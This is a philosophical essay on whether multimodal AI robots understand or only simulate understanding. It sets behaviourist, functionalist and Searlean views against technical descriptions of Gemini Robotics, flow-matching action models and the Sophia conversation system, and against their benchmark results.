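# Do AI-driven robots understand, or only simulate understanding?

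## The claim that robots prove a theory of mind, and the ideas behind it

Multimodal AI refers to neural networks that handle images, speech and text together. Engineers now build these networks into robots that can look over a kitchen, talk with the person in it, work out the steps of a chore and carry them out. Philosophers of mind ask whether such a robot understands what it hears and does, or only behaves as if it does. They were debating versions of this question long before such robots existed, and some now wonder whether building them has settled it.

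In the preface to *Social Robots with AI*, Seibt, Fazekas and Quick (2024) come close to claiming that robots prove two theories of mind. The volume collects the papers of the Robophilosophy conference held in Aarhus in August 2024, and its subject is social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. The three editors consider it part of the field's work to let such robots challenge philosophers' assumptions about mind and agency. They write that multimodal systems, particularly in robots, complete the loop between perception, thought and action, and that these achievements "seem to amount to an empirical proof of behaviourism and functionalism". Roughly, behaviourism holds that having a mind depends on how a thing behaves, and functionalism that it depends on how a thing's inner states are causally organised.

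The editors hedge their claim with "seem", and their next sentence mentions the limits of "current simulations of mentality". The two sentences are hard to reconcile. If functionalism is true, a robot with the right causal organisation has a mind, rather than a simulation of one. A robot without that organisation is poor evidence for functionalism. The editors don't offer a worked-out argument, though a preface isn't the place for one.

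The volume's contributors disagree about whether robots understand. One plenary abstract describes a hypothetical household robot, Rob, whose owner asks it to throw out the one faded rose among the dozen in a vase. Rob does so, which raises the question of whether it understands the formulae it processed. According to the abstract, a robot with the right mix of social planning, perception, attention and causal reasoning solves this problem, or at least a version of it. Another paper in the volume argues that connecting a language model to a robot's body is not enough to let the model understand the language it handles.

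Closing the loop between sensing and acting cannot be the whole case, since machines did that long ago. A thermostat, for example, senses the temperature and acts on it. *Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence* (2026), a historical study of two earlier writers on robots, criticises researchers who treat multimodal models as a nearly sufficient account of robot intelligence once the models can interpret instructions, take in a scene and drive behaviour from end to end. The new robots add to the middle of the loop, the part that the preface calls thought, and the dispute is over whether it deserves that word.

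### Intentionality and understanding

Much of the dispute concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for aboutness. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, which is not itself about anything. A belief can also be about something that does not exist, and Dennett and Haugeland's encyclopedia entry *Intentionality* (1987) gives the example of children who believe in Santa Claus.

The word "intentionality" is misleading because it suggests doing things on purpose. Speaks (2007), in another entry titled *Intentionality*, points out that intentions are only one kind of state with aboutness, and no more essential to it than beliefs are. A man who trips over a cable does not do it on purpose, but his belief a second later that there is a cable underfoot has intentionality because it is about the cable. Whether a state inside a robot is about the cup in front of it is therefore a separate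 question from whether the robot meant to knock the cup over.

A fuel gauge has aboutness too, but the position of its needle is about the petrol in the tank only because people designed the gauge and read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The driver's belief that the tank is nearly empty seems different, since nobody has to read it for it to be about the tank. Philosophers call this original intentionality, which Speaks defines as aboutness that cannot be explained by the aboutness of something else.

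In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland applied this contrast to machines by asking the reader to imagine a computer loaded with an encyclopedia that answers typed questions. A naive user might feel that someone was there. On the traditional view, the system is still a tool, and its answers refer to things because of the people who wrote the entries and the people who use them. Their description now fits many products.

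Dennett himself rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality. The ink on a shopping list has derived intentionality. If a shopper remembers the items instead, he argues, whatever stores them in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink. The entry lists Searle, Fodor, Dretske and Kripke among those who believe in original intentionality, and Quine, Davidson, Millikan and "almost everyone else in AI" among those who doubt it. If the doubters are right, having derived intentionality does not distinguish a robot from its owner.

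Understanding is harder to define, and Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the word has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts. Here it means grasping what words or situations mean. This definition deliberately leaves open what grasping requires beyond correct use, because a narrower one would decide the debate in favor of one side. If understanding is defined as the ability to respond correctly across a wide range of cases, a good enough robot understands by definition. If the definition includes conscious experience, no test of a robot's performance could show understanding until someone had settled whether the robot was conscious.

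Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what this grasping is. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) sorts them by what each treats as central. Some theorists stress causes, and hold that to understand a thing is to know what would happen if something about it changed. Others stress a cluster of abilities that still work in new cases, or how consistently a person's answers on related matters fit together, or the compression of many cases into one rule. Rob could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might find the faded flower in every vase in the house but be unable to explain why cut roses fade.

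Queloz and Beckmann argue that people need to know whether a machine understands so they can judge when to trust it. Their example is a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling case. She consulted it because the case was unusual, so a high benchmark score is little help, and she has to ask whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. Someone who leaves a robot alone with a frail parent faces much the same problem.

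The philosopher John Searle anticipated and rejected the argument that a robot might understand a little because understanding comes in degrees. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) says that he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, and insists that the same is true of a programmed computer. One can agree with him about the degrees and the clear cases and still doubt that he is right about the computer.

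### Behaviourism and functionalism

Behaviourism about the mind is the view that having a mind consists in behaving, and being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that she will drink if someone offers her water, and doesn't refer to anything inside her.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, other inner states and behaviour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing. On this view, an android would be in pain if a silicon state played the same role in it that neurons play in people.

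Behaviourism and functionalism are easy to confuse, as the preface does, because neither depends on what a thing is made of. But only functionalism defines a mental state partly by its relation to other inner states. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, so a functionalist includes that desire in the account of the belief. A functionalist therefore has to know something about what happens between a robot's camera and its arm, while a behaviourist does not.

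Writers on AI sometimes blur the difference between functionalism and behaviourism by using "functionalist" for any system that gets the right results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret AI performance, traces functionalism to Hilary Putnam's work of 1960 and describes most current AI systems as "functionalists", meaning that their outputs resemble those of natural minds but their internal mechanisms differ from human ones. Used this way, the word describes how a machine is designed. Only a behaviourist would be satisfied by similar outputs alone; a functionalist about the mind also requires internal states with the right causal roles, and the paper's label leaves open whether the machines have them.

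In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) drew on studies of the internal workings of language models to distinguish three levels of organisation. At the first level, a model links the many appearances of one thing under a single internal feature. At the second, it connects features into facts about the world and keeps track of changes. At the third, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. This evidence is closer to what a functionalist needs than any count of correct answers, though it concerns text models and not robots.

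### Simulating a thing and doing it

Sceptics often say that a robot merely simulates understanding, meaning that it reproduces the course or outward form of understanding without actually understanding. John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet and a simulated fire doesn't burn down a neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understood anything. People still use this comparison.

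A simulated storm is not a real storm, but simulating some things means actually doing them. A computer that simulates adding 17 and 25 has added them. Two programs that simulate a game of chess have played one, and a chess student could learn from the moves.

David Chalmers offers a way to tell the cases apart in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. His test is whether a property survives when we change a system's material, or move or stretch the whole system, while keeping the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Flying fails the test because an aeroplane can sit on the ground with its whole causal pattern intact. Digestion also fails, because pieces of metal that replaced the gut and interacted in the same pattern would not break down food. Chalmers calls a property that survives all such changes an organisational invariant. A simulation that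 copies the pattern actually has any such property, rather than only modelling it.

Chalmers argues that most mental properties are organisational invariants. He gives a functionalist reason for states such as belief and learning, which is that their causal role defines them. Testing for organisational invariance separates hurricanes from sums, but whether understanding passes depends on the theory of mind one already holds. Searle, for example, takes intentionality to be a biological phenomenon, as dependent on its chemistry as lactation is, and a computer model of lactation produces no milk. The rainstorm comparison likewise persuades only people who already think that understanding is like a storm.

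Searle also has a reply to the example of addition. When a computer types "4" in reply to "2 plus 2", the "4" means nothing to the computer, and the people who use it interpret it as a number. On this view, a simulated addition is an addition only to the extent that adding is producing the right marks. The chess example may hold up better, since a game of chess is little more than legal moves made in turn, though someone still has to count the marks as moves. Chalmers replies to the general worry that a program on paper is only symbols, but a running machine is a physical system whose circuits and voltages act on one another much as neurons do. He argues that the right kind of causation may be enough for meaning.

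For Searle's purposes, a simulation needs only the right input and output and some program in between. Chalmers's argument requires much more, because it applies to a system that shares the fine-grained causal organisation of a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary. Nobody built today's robots that way. Even if Chalmers is right that some program would be a mind, we still have to find out whether Rob's program is such a program.

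The word "simulation" can also be applied too broadly to robots. An arm modeled in a physics simulator lifts no physical object, but a robot in a kitchen really lifts a cup, and the cup can break if the robot's grip fails. The robot's grasping and moving are real whether or not it understands what it is doing. They are artificial, but that doesn't make them less real, just as urea made in a laboratory is still urea. Searle considered a computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. He accepted that the robot would move about but denied that this added any understanding.

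### Three questions to keep apart

Experiments show what robots can do, such as whether Rob takes out the right rose, and whether it still does so when the flowers are tulips or the owner asks for "the sad one". What a mind consists in is a separate question, and behaviourists, functionalists and Searle had given rival answers to it before any of these robots existed. Calling the robots "empirical proof" of a theory of mind assumes that facts about what robots can do can settle that question.

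Part of the difficulty is that behaviour can be treated either as evidence for a mind or as what having a mind consists of. Almost everyone accepts the first idea, but only behaviourists go on to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes the step between them as short and in some ways appealing. People learn words like "believe" by watching what others do, which can lead them to conclude that believing is nothing more than behaving in certain ways.

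Whether robots can prove a theory of mind also depends on what kind of claim the theory makes. Philosophical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean, and it is not obvious how a machine that clears a table could bear on the meaning of "thirsty". Some functionalists also make claims about meaning, while others leave it to scientific psychology to identify the causal roles of mental states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that, under functionalism, whether language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs depends on the role a belief has to play. If the role is a matter of dispositions in behaviour and thinking, the agents can qualify. If it is the role that psychologists find in human beings, they may not, because their internal workings differ so much from those of people.

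A proof would also need a result that the rival theories did not predict. Rob clearing the vase need not surprise Searle, who never denied that wiring and a program could produce the movements. He allowed that it would be rational to attribute intentionality to a robot if it behaved indistinguishably from a person over a large range and nobody knew anything more about it. But he would no longer do so on learning that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. A functionalist who learned the same thing would want to know what the program's inner states did.

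## How a robot turns sights and words into movement and speech

Engineers have published at least an outline of how several current robots get from camera images to arm movements, the part of the process that matters most to a functionalist. The usual design divides the work between two neural networks. One, the orchestrator, handles conversation with the user, plans and checks progress. The other, the action model, turns each short instruction into movement. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses this design. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) explains it with the example of a person who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London.

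### Packing a suitcase for London

The orchestrator is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. With the user's permission, it opens the travel itinerary and a recent weather forecast and uses them to choose clothes. It then writes a plan of instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". It passes the instructions to the action model one at a time, checking whether each step succeeded before going on to the next.

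The action model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movement commands. The orchestrator uses it as a tool, sending it a sentence to move the robot's arms just as it sends a query to run a web search.

Before the arms move, the action model generates text that splits the instruction into steps of a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes splits those steps into smaller motions, such as "close the gripper". Engineers call this text the model's thoughts. The model adds the text to its input before it computes a movement, so the words can affect what the arms do. Whether the words amount to beliefs or plans is a separate question.

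In one trial, the text changed as the humanoid robot Apollo packed objects into a white bag. Once Apollo's hand had closed on a tennis ball, the text switched from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag. Later, a water bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left, and the next line of text was about picking up the bottle with the left hand. The action model did this without a separate program for detecting success or failure.

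This division of labour makes it hard to say which part of the robot would do the understanding. The orchestrator has the weather forecast but doesn't control the joints, while the action model closes the gripper on the jacket but gets an instruction that doesn't mention the weather. A person who found the jacket torn might put it back, because she would remember why she was packing it. For this robot to do the same, the orchestrator would have to detect the tear in the camera images and send the action model a new instruction. One could reply that brains divide their labour too, and that the question is whether the whole robot understands.

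### From random noise to a movement

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a version of the action model small enough to run on the robot itself. The model takes text, images and the robot's readings of its own body, such as the positions of its joints, and outputs numbers that specify movements.

Two other networks that turn sights and words into movement are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes the design of both. In the paper's experiments, each model received the instruction, the state of the robot's body, and two camera views, one from the robot's wrist and one of the table.

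A vision-language network, called the backbone, converts the images and words into long lists of numbers. A much smaller network, the action expert, uses this output to produce a short series of movements called an action chunk. In π0.5, the backbone has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the action expert has about 300 million. The action expert in π0.5 draws on the backbone at each layer. In GR00T N1.7, special layers carry the backbone's output into the action expert, and by default only every fourth layer gives it access to the words.

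Both action experts learn by a method called flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible movement. Training begins with a recorded movement, for example one in which an arm reaches for a jacket. Call the recorded chunk x₁. It is a table of numbers that gives the command for each joint at each moment. The training program also fills a table of the same size with random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and this is x₀. It then blends the two:

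xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that the program picks at random to set the proportions of the blend. The blend, xₜ, is pure noise when t is 0, the recorded movement when t is 1, and a mix of the two in between.

The action expert receives the blend xₜ, the value of t, and the backbone's encoding of the images and instruction, which Wulff and Cangelosi write as o. From these it has to predict the target velocity:

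x₁ − x₀

The target velocity is the difference between the recorded movement and the noise, so it gives the direction and distance from one to the other. "Velocity" here means the rate at which the blend changes as t rises, not the speed of the arm. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and this target, averaged over many recordings, noise samples and values of t.

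Suppose a chunk contains a single number, with a recorded command of 1.5 and noise of −0.5. A quarter of the way from the noise to the command, when t is 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0. The target velocity is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. Moving from 0 at that velocity for the remaining three quarters of the way gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the recorded command.

When the robot is at work, the program starts with fresh noise and no recording to aim for. The action expert computes a velocity, and the program shifts the numbers a little in that direction. It repeats these two steps until t reaches 1. The robot carries out the resulting movements, and the process starts over with new camera images.

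Starting from noise helps because a robot can often do a task in several good ways, such as lifting a jacket by the left shoulder or by the right. A network trained with the same squared-error penalty to predict one movement directly would tend to average the two and reach for the collar. With flow matching, different random starts can lead to different movements, each resembling something in the recordings. Other action models avoid this averaging by choosing movements from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model chooses its next word.

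Wulff and Cangelosi point out that the action expert gets its information about the scene and the instruction only through the backbone's encoding. If the backbone confuses the jacket with a dressing gown, the action expert has no other source that could correct the mistake. Neither model has a separate component that links words to objects, so any such link has to arise from training. The design therefore lets words steer the arm but does not guarantee that they will, and researchers have had to test for this separately.

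### Where the skills come from

Gemini Robotics 1.5 was trained on text, images and video from the internet, and on recordings of robots doing thousands of tasks. The recordings came from three quite different machines: ALOHA, a robot with two arms at a table; a pair of industrial arms made by Franka; and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik.

A recording from one robot doesn't fit another robot's joints, so engineers used to train a separate model for each machine. The Gemini Robotics Team instead trained one model on recordings from three robots, including ALOHA and Apollo. The team then tested each robot on tasks that only another robot's recordings covered. For instance, ALOHA's recordings included opening a wardrobe, while Apollo's included nothing similar. The combined model did significantly better on these tasks than models trained on a single robot's data, which did poorly. So it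 had learned something about opening wardrobes that was more general than a list of joint angles for one machine.

Adapting a model to a new robot body still takes extra training, though less than it used to. In July 2026, DeepMind tested its on-device model on two kinds of robot that it had introduced to the model only in the last stage of training. On one of them, the SO101, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the model received more hours of data per task. The previous version never got above 6.7%. On the other, made by Dexmate, the new version reached 75.6% and the old one 33.3%. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that adaptation typically takes fewer than 200 examples. But DeepMind says a known weakness of the on-device model is its limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in training.

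More recently, engineers have begun to use AI to produce the practice material. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how DeepMind trained its newest robot model using Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's latest general models. Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from scenes that real cameras had recorded. DeepMind combined these with real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of touch data from robots handling objects.

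### What the robots can do

The 2025 results are an outdated guide to what robots can do, but they show how engineers score robots. The Gemini Robotics Team built a benchmark of 230 tasks and mostly reported progress scores, which give credit for partly finished work. In one task, stamping a sheet of paper, the robot earned 0.25 for grasping the stamp, 0.75 for moving it over the paper and 1 for stamping. A progress score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the robot finished the task eight times out of ten.

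The team tested how well the model handled four kinds of novelty. They changed the look of the scene, for example with different lighting or extra objects. They reworded instructions, added typos or switched languages. They moved objects or replaced them with others of a different shape, so that the robot had to adjust its movements. They also set new tasks in new surroundings. On ALOHA, Gemini Robotics 1.5 beat both of its predecessors on all four, with substantial gains on everything except the look of the scene. It also beat the earlier model on all four on the Franka arms and Apollo, but that comparison was less fair because the earlier model had been trained on less data.

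Some theorists treat understanding as a cluster of abilities that still work in new cases. For them, these tests are more relevant than a high score on familiar tasks, but the tests are still fairly easy. One of the new tasks was hanging a blue hat on a hook, which is only a little beyond the training of a robot that has hung up other things.

Writing out thoughts before moving helped too. The team gave the robots jobs with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, and compared the same model with its written thoughts switched on and off. Progress scores were considerably higher with the thoughts on. According to the team, going straight from "sort the clothes" to joint commands is hard, and the written text divides this into two easier translations, from the request to a short description of a motion, and from that description to the motion itself.

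The orchestrator mattered more for longer jobs. The team tested eight, including packing a suitcase, and some required web searches. The action model alone had progress scores of at most 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. When the team replaced its robot-specialised orchestrator with a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total failure rate rose from 22% to 44.5%. Most of the increase came from bad plans and wrong instructions, which rose from 9% to 25.5%. Failures by the action model rose from 9% to 13%, even though both systems used the same one, perhaps because it was getting worse instructions.

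In July 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body. Earlier versions controlled only the upper body. Parada gives the example of asking the Apollo 2 robot to put a watering can into a green bin on a low shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates that varied widely with the task and the type of hand.

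| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, using its whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Handle a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms with two-fingered grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
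| | Sort tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The same trained model produced all of these results. The gap between its scores for unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is especially large. Utomo (2026) suggests in *Gemini Robotics 2* that unscrewing tolerates some imprecision, while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. If so, the low score for screwing in reflects a lack of dexterity more than a failure to understand the request. A person with stiff fingers may also fail to screw in a bulb despite understanding what to do.

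DeepMind tried to test planning separately from dexterity by having the orchestrator direct either an action model or a person operating the robot by remote control. Utomo reports that the new orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 60% with the action model and 74% with the person, so the action model probably caused some of the failures. But the 74% may overstate how well the orchestrator plans, because a human operator can make sense of a vague instruction and recover from a clumsy grasp without being told to.

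The orchestrator also has to work out from video how a job is going. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two tests of this. In one, the model had to find the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and it was right 91.3% of the time. In the other, it had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from barely started to nearly finished. It did better than competing models but was still right only 57.4% of the time. A robot that misjudges its progress may stop before the job is done or keep trying after it has finished.

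DeepMind announced the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. A gain of that size on the ziplock bag task would raise the success rate from 40% to between 52% and 80%.

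The most impressive result comes from two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car on the line required. They succeeded 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the technology works outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence of general ability, because the models had several weeks of additional training and the robots repeated one kind of job. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Parada acknowledged that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

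### Adding conversation, a face and gestures

A social robot needs other information from its camera. In *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots*, Janssens and Belpaeme (2025) argue that it should recognise whom it is talking to, pick up cues such as facial expressions, and be able to refer to things in the room. They consider the cues especially difficult. Existing programs could label a face as happy or sad, but the same expression can mean different things in different people and situations, and it may last only a fraction of a second.

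In *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe ARISE, a system they built that combines conversation, memory, facial expression and gesture. They ran it on Sophia, a Hanson Robotics humanoid robot with a mechanical face. In one demonstration, a user asks Sophia whose bag is in the room. Sophia's software has to tell the people and the bags apart in the camera image and retrieve from memory which bag belongs to whom.

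When someone speaks to Sophia, a multimodal model receives the sound and the current camera image. A routing step decides whether to search the robot's long-term memory, which holds facts about users and records of earlier events, and whether to search the web. The model then writes a reply based on the sound, the image and any search results.

Sophia can also speak first. The software considers this only when the person is silent, the robot is idle and some time has passed since the last exchange. A vision-language model then processes the camera image and outputs either "initiate" or "wait". Memory doesn't influence this choice, though it does affect what Sophia says afterwards. People usually start talking because they have something to say, whereas Sophia may remind a user of something only after it has started talking for another reason.

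Cheng and colleagues gave Sophia 37 fixed postures for gesturing, each with a written description of what it conveys and when it is suitable. A language model reads the reply and proposes three sequences of postures. A second step compares the sequences for meaning, social fit and timing, then picks one and adjusts it if necessary. A fixed table converts each posture into motor positions. This method is much more restricted than flow matching, which can produce movements that nobody listed in advance, but it ensures that Sophia's body can perform every gesture the language model selects.

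One program converts the sound of Sophia's speech into facial movements, and another converts those movements into commands for the motors in the face. The first program takes only the sound as input, so the expression depends on how the reply sounds and not on any separate record of how Sophia feels. The software delays each piece of speech until the matching facial movement is ready, and it times the gestures by the progress of the speech.

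To test the system, Cheng and colleagues recruited 20 people to talk with Sophia, using a script but with freedom to ask follow-up questions. The participants rated the conversations from 1 to 5. The full system scored 4.38 for overall quality. The researchers then switched off one part at a time:

| Version | Fits the situation | Consistent with earlier conversation | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
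| Full system | 4.34 | 4.25 | 4.31 |
| Without camera images | 2.90 | 4.08 | 4.06 |
| Without long-term memory | 3.78 | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| Without speaking first | 4.23 | 4.16 | 3.12 |

This experiment is of some interest to functionalists because it shows that each part affects the behaviour differently. Removing the camera images mainly makes the behaviour fit the situation less well, and removing the memory mainly makes it less consistent. These results are a first step towards describing the role of the robot's inner states. The ratings measure how the conversation seemed to the person in it, not whether Sophia understood any of it.

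A second study, also with 20 participants, used scripted dialogues to compare ways of producing gestures. One used EMAGE, a program that generates movements from speech and was designed for virtual characters. Participants found Sophia's usual gestures more natural and more expressive than EMAGE's, but the scores for overall response quality, 4.09 and 3.98, did not differ significantly in statistical terms. Choosing gestures for their meaning apparently affected the overall impression less than one might expect.

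Sophia is also slow. On average, it began replying 5.2 seconds after a person stopped speaking, whereas Janssens and Belpaeme give one second as the usual maximum for natural conversation. Composing the reply took 3.3 seconds, generating the speech and facial movements took 1.9, and sending the commands to the robot took 0.003. An otherwise similar system that generated the speech and facial movements one after the other took almost 14 seconds.

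## Whether the right behaviour is enough for a mind

Success rates and conversation ratings measure what a robot does, and a philosophical behaviourist thinks there is nothing else to measure. *Social Robots with AI* suggests that a robot could prove this view right. Whether one could depends on what behaviourists mean and on how well their view survives three objections that predate these robots.

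### Mental words as words for dispositions

Logical positivists in Vienna developed one version of the view around 1930. According to Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, they modelled it on mathematics. Logicians had shown how to replace talk about numbers with talk about sets, so that the number one is the set of all sets with a single member. The positivists hoped to replace talk about minds with talk about actual and possible behaviour. Carl Hempel, a philosopher close to the group, took "Paul has a toothache" to abbreviate a list of things that anyone could check, such as that Paul weeps, that he says his tooth hurts when asked, and that the tooth is decayed. Putnam points out that nobody ever carried out this translation for minds, as the logicians had for numbers.

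Gilbert Ryle's version, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treats mental words as words for dispositions. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), quotes Ryle's comparison with brittleness. To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name an event in the glass that causes the breaking. Likewise, to say that a woman is in pain is to say what she would do in various circumstances. On this view, for Rob, the household robot, to understand the request to throw out the faded rose would consist in many facts about what it would do. For example, it would pick the same rose if the vase stood on another table, and it would ask which one to take if two had faded.

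Behaviourism in psychology is a different doctrine from philosophical behaviourism, which is a claim about what it is to be in pain. John Watson and B. F. Skinner wanted psychologists to measure behaviour and stop explaining it by inner mental states. Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness* (2025), cite Watson's argument that an experimenter can assume that consciousness is present or absent without changing how she studies behaviour. They describe Skinner's objection to mental states as practical, whereas the positivists objected to hidden mental events in principle. A psychologist could follow Watson's rules in the laboratory and still believe that pains are real events inside people.

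### From typed conversation to everything a body can do

Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Philosophers disagree about whether Turing was a behaviourist. Block reads the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, while Goncalves (2020) reads Turing as a realist who expected a mechanical mind to exist and meant to build one.

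Either way, the judge may be easily fooled. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block concludes that it would be silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. He removes the judge and defines intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

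People can do much more than type, such as recognise objects, pick them up and describe them. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, therefore proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything people can do among real objects and people, and a person must be unable to tell its behaviour from a human's. The robot need not look human. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* ranks this test between the typed test and a stricter one that also compares what happens inside the robot with what happens inside a person.

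Harnad thinks the robotic test escapes Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined following a program by hand and producing good replies in Chinese without understanding the language. Harnad asks what would happen if Searle tried this with a robot that appears to see. If Searle receives only the output of the robot's camera, he isn't doing everything the robot does. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them. So he can't do the robot's whole job and still report that he sees nothing.

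This blocks one argument against the robot but doesn't show that the robot sees, and Harnad agrees that no test of this kind can guarantee a mind. He even says that nobody has evidence of any mind but their own. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) objects that this undercuts Harnad's case for extending the test from conversation to physical action, because if behaviour is no evidence of thought, testing more of it can't help. Harnad also supports the extension because fewer wrong theories of how people work could reproduce everything people do than could reproduce their conversation alone.

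No robot is close to passing. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), a task-by-task review of robotics for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. One company's robots folded T-shirts successfully 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time, but they took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. The closest any robot had come to assembling flat-pack furniture was holding planks in place while a human drove the screws. Few demonstrations showed a skill carrying over to new objects or rooms. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 realistic household activities, fully completed 12.4% of tasks.

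Such results date quickly. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of a robot closing a rubbish bag, but by July Apollo 2 could sometimes tie one. The roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges in September 2025 and expected them to last for years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. But Harnad's test has no list of challenges to prepare for, because it covers whatever people can do. Sophia would fail it because of its five-second pauses. The test also includes learning a new job while doing it, which robots still can't do as people can, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*.

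Failing the test doesn't show that a robot has no mind, since a cat would fail it too. Passing is at most sufficient for having a mind, and the objections to behaviourism concern whether it is sufficient at all.

### Pain that never shows

Putnam bases his objection on a comparison with polio. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam infers that "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. He thinks "pain" works the same way, because pains normally cause wincing and groaning, and a cause is not made up of its effects.

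Putnam then imagines a community of super-Spartans. The adults have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain, though they feel it and dislike it as much as anyone. They will admit to being in pain, but only in a pleasant, even voice. Because a behaviourist might point out that the children still cry, Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, children are born already speaking the adults' language and sharing their ideology.

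Suppose one adult gives up the ideology, begins to wince, and says the pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist can now say that the species feels pain, but this absurdly makes the pain of all the others depend on whether this one person ever lived. In a stricter version of the story, the super-super-Spartans never even mention their pain.

The most promising reply replaces dispositions with capacities. As a first approximation, Block writes a disposition as a list of conditionals that link inputs to outputs:

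if i₁, then o₁; if i₂, then o₂; and so on

A capacity also mentions the state that the system is in:

if sₐ and iₐ, then oₐ; if s_b and i_b, then o_b; and so on

A clever person who plays the fool or is paralysed has no disposition to answer well but keeps the capacity. Behaviourists can therefore define intelligence by capacities rather than dispositions, but this works badly for pain, because a super-Spartan, who hides all pain, has the capacity to wince even when nothing hurts. The behaviourist could say instead that a super-Spartan in pain is one who would wince right now if he stopped wanting to hide it, but that explains pain by means of another mental state, the desire to hide it.

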